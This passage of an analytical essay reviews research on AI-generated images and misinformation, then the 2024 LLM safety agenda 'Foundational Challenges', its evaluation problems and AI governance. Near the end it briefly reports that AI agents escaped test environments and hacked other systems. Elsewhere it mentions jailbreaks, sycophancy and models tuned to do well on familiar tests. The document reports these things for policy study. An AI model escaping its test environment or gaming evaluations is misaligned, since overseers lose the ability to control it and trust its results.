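The researchers also see "a clear risk of eroding public trust" in harmless fakes, even humorous ones. A person who was fooled by the fake image of the Pope's jacket may doubt the next genuine photograph, and politicians can exploit that doubt. This is an argument rather than a finding, because their data don't measure trust or belief.

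Simon, Altay and Mercier made the best-known opposing case in the same journal a year earlier. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), they argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, yet most people saw few of them, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions sought them out. Adding to the supply doesn't give people more time to read. They also expect better quality to change little, since Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible and AI can also help reliable journalists. They cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance. Their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies, and they accept that the effects could be worse elsewhere.

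Both sides think demand matters, so they are closer than their titles suggest, but they differ over whether people's demand for false content has already been met. In the first hours of a war or a disaster, many people want pictures of events nobody has photographed yet, and a generator can supply them at once. This seems the most plausible case for a multiplier. But people can also repost old photographs with new captions, and they often do. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection, genuine media in a misleading context made up 60% of the image posts and 76% of the video posts.

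The elections of 2023 and 2024 went better than many had feared. A week before the American vote, CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* (2024), from a think tank in Washington, described widely circulated synthetic content in most of that year's elections. The volumes were small, though. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected estimates from many countries:

| Where | What researchers or organisations counted | AI-generated |
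|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| United Kingdom | viral AI fakes during the general election | 16 cases |
| EU and France | viral AI fakes during both elections | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | content checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms | misinformation checked by fact-checkers | under 1% |

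The hardest case is Slovakia, where a fake recording of the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 election. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay point to distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling as likelier reasons for the result. The recording's effect remains unknown because there is no way to observe how people would have voted without it.

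They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. That seems right for 2024, but it's less reassuring for later elections, because image and video generators have since improved a great deal and the number of AI-generated videos with notes has grown quickly.

There is less evidence on trust. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), which takes a position close to Corsi's, argues that once fakes are common and hard to tell apart from real media, people will rationally discount all digital evidence. Simon and Altay found little sign of this and think people may instead rely more on sources they already trust. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), the International Panel on the Information Environment reviewed 24 experimental publications with 33,801 participants and found that scepticism towards visual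 misinformation has increased over time. This could mean that people have become better at spotting fakes or, more worryingly, that they now doubt everything. To find out which, researchers would need to track how often people reject genuine pictures.

### No blanket ban

Corsi and his co-authors think that outright bans on AI-generated content "may be excessive", because a significant part of it is satire. They didn't count satire, so this rests on their reading of the tweets, but other evidence supports them. One analysis of AI use in elections worldwide, which Simon and Altay cite, found that half of the uses weren't deceptive. A general ban would also have covered the viral AI videos of Emmanuel Macron singing and dancing, which the French president compiled to promote a summit on AI.

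### Marks and labels

They prefer rules that show where content came from without suppressing the content, through mandatory disclosure, machine-readable marks and detection tools. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a later paper on AI and disinformation that Corsi co-wrote, also favours rules that require platforms to label AI-generated content or verify sources. It adds measures for the companies that build the models, such as technical safeguards and continuous monitoring for misuse.

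The EU has gone furthest with marking. Its AI Act requires providers of generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible, with an exemption for minor edits. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to comply. A provider can hide a watermark in the image, attach information about its origin to the file, or keep a private log of everything its system generates and check suspicious content against it. The Act originally scheduled this duty for August 2026, and an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has since changed parts of the Act's timetable, so it is too early to judge the duty's results.

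Knott and colleagues expect an arms race between people who build detectors and people who try to evade them. Anyone running an openly available model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to do so. Marking AI images also doesn't help with genuine photographs that have false captions, the most common kind of visual misinformation on X. Knott and colleagues support a broader system that records when and where a camera took a picture. This could help with both problems, but camera makers, news organisations and platforms would need to take part.

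Marks help ordinary users only if a platform turns them into labels. In the experiments covered by the International Panel's review, labels made misleading content seem slightly less credible on average, but the effect varied widely between designs and contexts. The reviewers advise against relying on labels alone. Corrections that people see before the false content worked more consistently.

### Detectors and volunteers

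Corsi and his co-authors want researchers and companies to develop open and reliable detectors. They also want human judgement, because new models tend to evade detection. This could come from Community Notes or from portals where users can report suspected fakes and contest wrong decisions. They consider human judgement especially important if governments make filtering or disclosure compulsory.

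They were right about detectors. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The specialised detectors managed 58% to 62%, and the best general model, GPT-5-mini, about 70%. Performance fell as image generators improved. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. (Newer and larger models may do better than the small ones in this test.)

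An accuracy of 70% is worse in practice than it sounds, because most images on a platform are real. GPT-5-mini caught 55% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 15% of the real images. At these rates, if 100 out of 10,000 images on a platform were AI-generated, the model would catch 55 and wrongly flag about 1,490 real ones, so about 96% of its warnings would be false.

Volunteers do reasonably well with the fakes they notice. Posts with AI-generated videos had a 36% chance of getting a note that reached consensus, compared with about 30% for other misleading videos. But the first note took longer to appear, a median of 11.3 hours compared with 9.1 for miscaptioned videos. The volunteers are also less independent of AI than Corsi's argument requires. Many notes link to a chatbot's answer as evidence that a picture is fake, and Grok, the AI system that notes mention most often, identified only 52%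 of the AI-generated images in the test.

### Limits on political and sexual content

Corsi and his co-authors say that lawmakers could consider targeted restrictions on political manipulation, sexually explicit material and other cases of malicious intent.

Political manipulation is the hardest of these to define. Their own label for political content covers both a fake announcement that Joe Biden is drafting Americans to fight in Ukraine and a joke about a politician, but a law would have to distinguish between them. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026), a background paper for a group of governments, suggests a limited role for criminal law against harmful acts such as fraud, impersonation and electoral interference. This seems more workable than a rule on political deepfakes in general, because courts already have experience judging fraud and impersonation.

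The case for restricting sexual deepfakes doesn't depend on the dispute over misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier, who think fears about misinformation are overblown, warn that those fears distract from non-consensual pornography, which mostly harms women. Labels and notes are of little use here, since a fake nude picture humiliates the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude pictures of real people, and the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Corsi's study offers no evidence on how common such pictures are, because he and his co-authors didn't label sexual content.

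## The 2024 research agenda on the safety of large language models

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. In 2024 Corsi contributed to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a long research agenda on these models. It describes 18 unsolved problems and includes more than 200 research questions. The agenda appeared as a preprint in April 2024 and in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research that September.

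*Foundational Challenges* has 42 authors. The paper and its website both list Corsi and 15 others as advisers, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, his co-author on the Reddit study, but neither specifies which passages the advisers worked on. In a post about the paper, its senior author, David Krueger (2024), credits his doctoral student Usman Anwar with conceiving and leading the project and doing much of the research and writing. Because the agenda is a collective work, it doesn't show what Corsi himself thinks about each challenge.

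Anwar and colleagues call a model aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends, and for simplicity they take that human to be the developer. An aligned model can still fail because it isn't capable enough, or be dangerous if the developer intends something dangerous. They define safety separately, as being unlikely to contribute to unplanned and undesirable harms. They say this definition excludes intentional harm, which fits awkwardly with the rest of the agenda because deliberate misuse is one of their 18 challenges. Assurance, the other term in the title, means any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned.

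### How the authors chose the challenges

The agenda defines a challenge as "foundational" if safety and alignment would be very difficult to assure without overcoming it. It gives priority to foundational challenges that are unambiguous, ready for research and relevant to the harms of current and forthcoming models. Seven concern the scientific understanding of LLMs, such as how a model learns from examples in a prompt. Six concern development and deployment methods, including defences against "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The remaining five are sociotechnical, meaning they involve society as much as the technology. Examples are whose values a model should follow and how LLMs will affect jobs.

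The agenda doesn't rank its 18 problems, and its definition of "foundational" doesn't help a funder choose if they can afford to support work on only three. Solving all 18 also isn't strictly necessary, since the authors say that governance could sometimes substitute for technical solutions by preventing unsafe models from being built or released.

Krueger defends the breadth as deliberate. He thinks junior safety researchers cluster around a few topics, such as jailbreaks and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and should spread out because it is uncertain which research will succeed. He and Anwar had in mind a first-year doctoral student looking for a topic, and meant each question to be about the size of a dissertation. This is a good answer for students, who would crowd together again if they all followed one ranking, but it is less useful to a government with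 a single budget.

The agenda does suggest a partial order of priorities, though. Anwar and colleagues argue that effective governance needs a scientific understanding of the models, dependable auditing tools and methods for reducing risk, and that all three are underdeveloped. Progress on evaluation would therefore help governance too, which seems a reasonable argument for putting evaluation near the top.

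The authors acknowledge that 13 of the 18 challenges are fully technical, that their discussion of governance leans towards the United States, Europe and China, and that they avoid speculative risks. They also exclude recommender systems, the subject of Corsi's Twitter study, although they consider the safety of those systems highly important.

### Estimating what a model can do

One challenge in the scientific group is establishing which capabilities a model has. Researchers usually rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, but a benchmark score doesn't show why a model failed a question. The model may lack the ability, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or safety training may have suppressed the ability. Success can also mislead, because a model's abilities have a different "shape" from a person's. For example, GPT-4 was much worse at a counting task when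 the correct answer was an unusual number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100.

Anwar and colleagues discuss three ways to make claims about capabilities more precise. One is to write a capability as f|<sub>A</sub> ≈ g, which means that the model f gives roughly the same results as a target function g for inputs in a set A. If g is addition and A is the whole numbers below 1,000, the claim covers only those sums. Another is to look inside the network for a "circuit" that performs addition, even if the model rarely uses it. The third, borrowed from the psychology of intelligence, is to look for a few underlying factors that explain why some models score better than others across many tests.

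The circuit approach seems the most useful for dangerous capabilities, because it could reveal an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out, but it depends on interpretability tools that aren't yet reliable. One of the research questions is how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing every possible input. The proof would have to hold for unfamiliar prompts and after further training, since either can expose abilities that earlier tests missed.

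### Problems with evaluations

One challenge in the development group is that evaluations are confounded, meaning that factors other than the ability being tested affect the score. Prompts are one such factor. Researchers raised GPT-4's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 53.9% to 84.3% by using special prompting and a tool for running code, so the lower figure greatly underestimated what a user could do with the model.

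Contamination can make a model seem more capable than it is, because the model may remember the answers to test questions that were in its training data. One study found that GPT-4 did better on popular programming and mathematics problems than on obscure ones, but only for problems published before its training data ended. Contamination is hard to prevent because text spreads across the web. Blocking the original sources of one well-known benchmark reduced contamination by only 1.5%.

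Developers also train models to behave well in familiar tests. ChatGPT showed little stereotyping in simple evaluations but a lot when researchers told it to adopt a persona. When other LLMs grade the answers, they tend to prefer long ones and their own writing.

The history of SWE-bench Verified supports these worries. In this benchmark, models try to fix real software problems, and tests check their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that the company audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so there is no simple way to correct the results. New problems would avoid contamination for a while, but they need equally careful checking and will eventually leak too.

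### Misinformation and manipulation

The challenge on misuse covers threats from cyberattacks to biological weapons, and its passage on misinformation is the closest to Corsi's research. Anwar and colleagues argue that LLMs lower the barrier to propaganda. Studies had found that the models could write deceptive text about as persuasively as humans, but faster and more cheaply. Anwar and colleagues are particularly concerned about personalisation. LLMs tend to be sycophantic, telling people what they seem to want to hear, and a propagandist might use this to tailor misleading content to a group or an individual.

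This argument is mostly about supply and, unlike Corsi's study of AI-generated media, has little on demand or how platforms spread content. However, the agenda does call for research on how likely and effective such campaigns are.

One of its questions is about reaching a "calibrated understanding" of how LLMs could amplify misinformation campaigns, and how much human expertise a targeted campaign would still need. A good answer would estimate how many more people a campaign could persuade with an LLM than without one on the same budget. If an LLM cut the cost of a post from £5 to 5p, to use invented numbers, a campaign could publish 100 times as many. But if the platform still showed them to the same 10,000 people, the campaign might persuade hardly anyone new. The saving would matter much more if the extra posts reached new readers or persuaded each reader more effectively.

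There is now good evidence on persuasion, though not on reach. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. The researchers used 19 LLMs to try to change people's minds in conversation on 707 political issues, and measured how far opinions moved compared with a control group. In relative terms, extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Personalisation added less than one point on a 100-point scale.

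The most persuasive models made many factual claims in their conversations. The researchers checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

This supports the agenda's general concern about manipulation but not its emphasis on personalisation, at least for the kinds of personal information the researchers tried. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas people on social media can ignore a chatbot that brings up politics. The results therefore show what effect a conversation can have, but not how many such conversations would happen.

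Another question in the agenda is whether anyone can reliably attribute text to an LLM. An answer would need to include error rates for paraphrased text and for human writing. Text watermarks are unlikely to be enough, since they have the same weakness as image watermarks when models are openly available.

Another question is how to build better tools against misinformation on platforms, including tools that use LLMs. Anwar and colleagues describe community-based fact-checking as a successful approach. The topic is close to Corsi's interests, but nothing in the paper connects him to the passage. "Successful" is rather generous, given how late most Community Notes arrive and how few ever appear. The clearest test of a new tool would be a randomised trial that measured whether people who saw its corrections believed and shared fewer false claims than people who didn't.

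### Governance

Anwar and colleagues use "governance" to mean laws as well as industry standards, codes of ethics and company policies. In 2024 they considered most efforts to govern LLMs ill-defined, voluntary or both. Governments move slowly and lack expertise, while AI companies lobby them and fund much of the academic research that might otherwise provide independent advice. Competition makes this worse because a developer that takes risks to get ahead puts pressure on the others to follow, even though most may prefer to be careful.

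The authors compare rules that apply at different points:

| What the rules govern | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Penalties for making harmful deepfakes | Skilled offenders can hide, and the law often acts after the harm |
| Deployment | A licence before release | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Development | Standards for training and testing | Companies hold most of the expertise and can conceal what they do |
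| Data | Limits on training with biological data | It is hard to verify what data a developer used |
| Computing power | Oversight through the companies that rent it out | Developers might spread training across many ordinary computers |

Rules that apply early can stop a dangerous system from being built, but they may also block harmless uses. Later rules target harm more precisely but miss more of it.

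The disagreement over openly released models is partly about how to act before there is enough evidence. Elizabeth Seger, another co-author of the Reddit study, and her colleagues argued in 2023 that LLMs may soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Other researchers want governments to study how much risk open models add beyond existing tools, such as web search, before considering further restrictions. They also worry that small developers couldn't afford to comply. Waiting for evidence is riskier here than usual because the open release of a dangerous model can't be undone.

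One of the 34 questions on governance is how to establish who is accountable when an LLM causes harm. A court should be able to use the answer to divide responsibility when, for example, one company releases a model, another builds a product on it and a customer misuses the product. Another question concerns technical tools for verifying whether a developer followed particular practices. These tools would have to work even when a developer tries to cheat, ideally without exposing trade secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025) is a later agenda devoted to this kind of technical work. A third governance question is whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress. Research can establish whether a slowdown is enforceable and what its drawbacks would be, but the decision also depends on how much risk people will accept.

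The law has changed since 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

An early test of the EU's new powers may concern how AI models are developed. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right,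 the EU's powers have a gap at the development stage, where Anwar and colleagues expected rules to be especially hard to enforce.

The agenda criticised companies' safety policies as voluntary and lacking outside analysis. American states have since made some of these voluntary practices compulsory. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, a much weaker deterrent than the EU's.

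Illinois has gone further on outside scrutiny. A law signed in July 2026 made it the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can check a company's records and procedures with existing methods, but judging whether its models are safe will be much harder unless evaluations improve by then.
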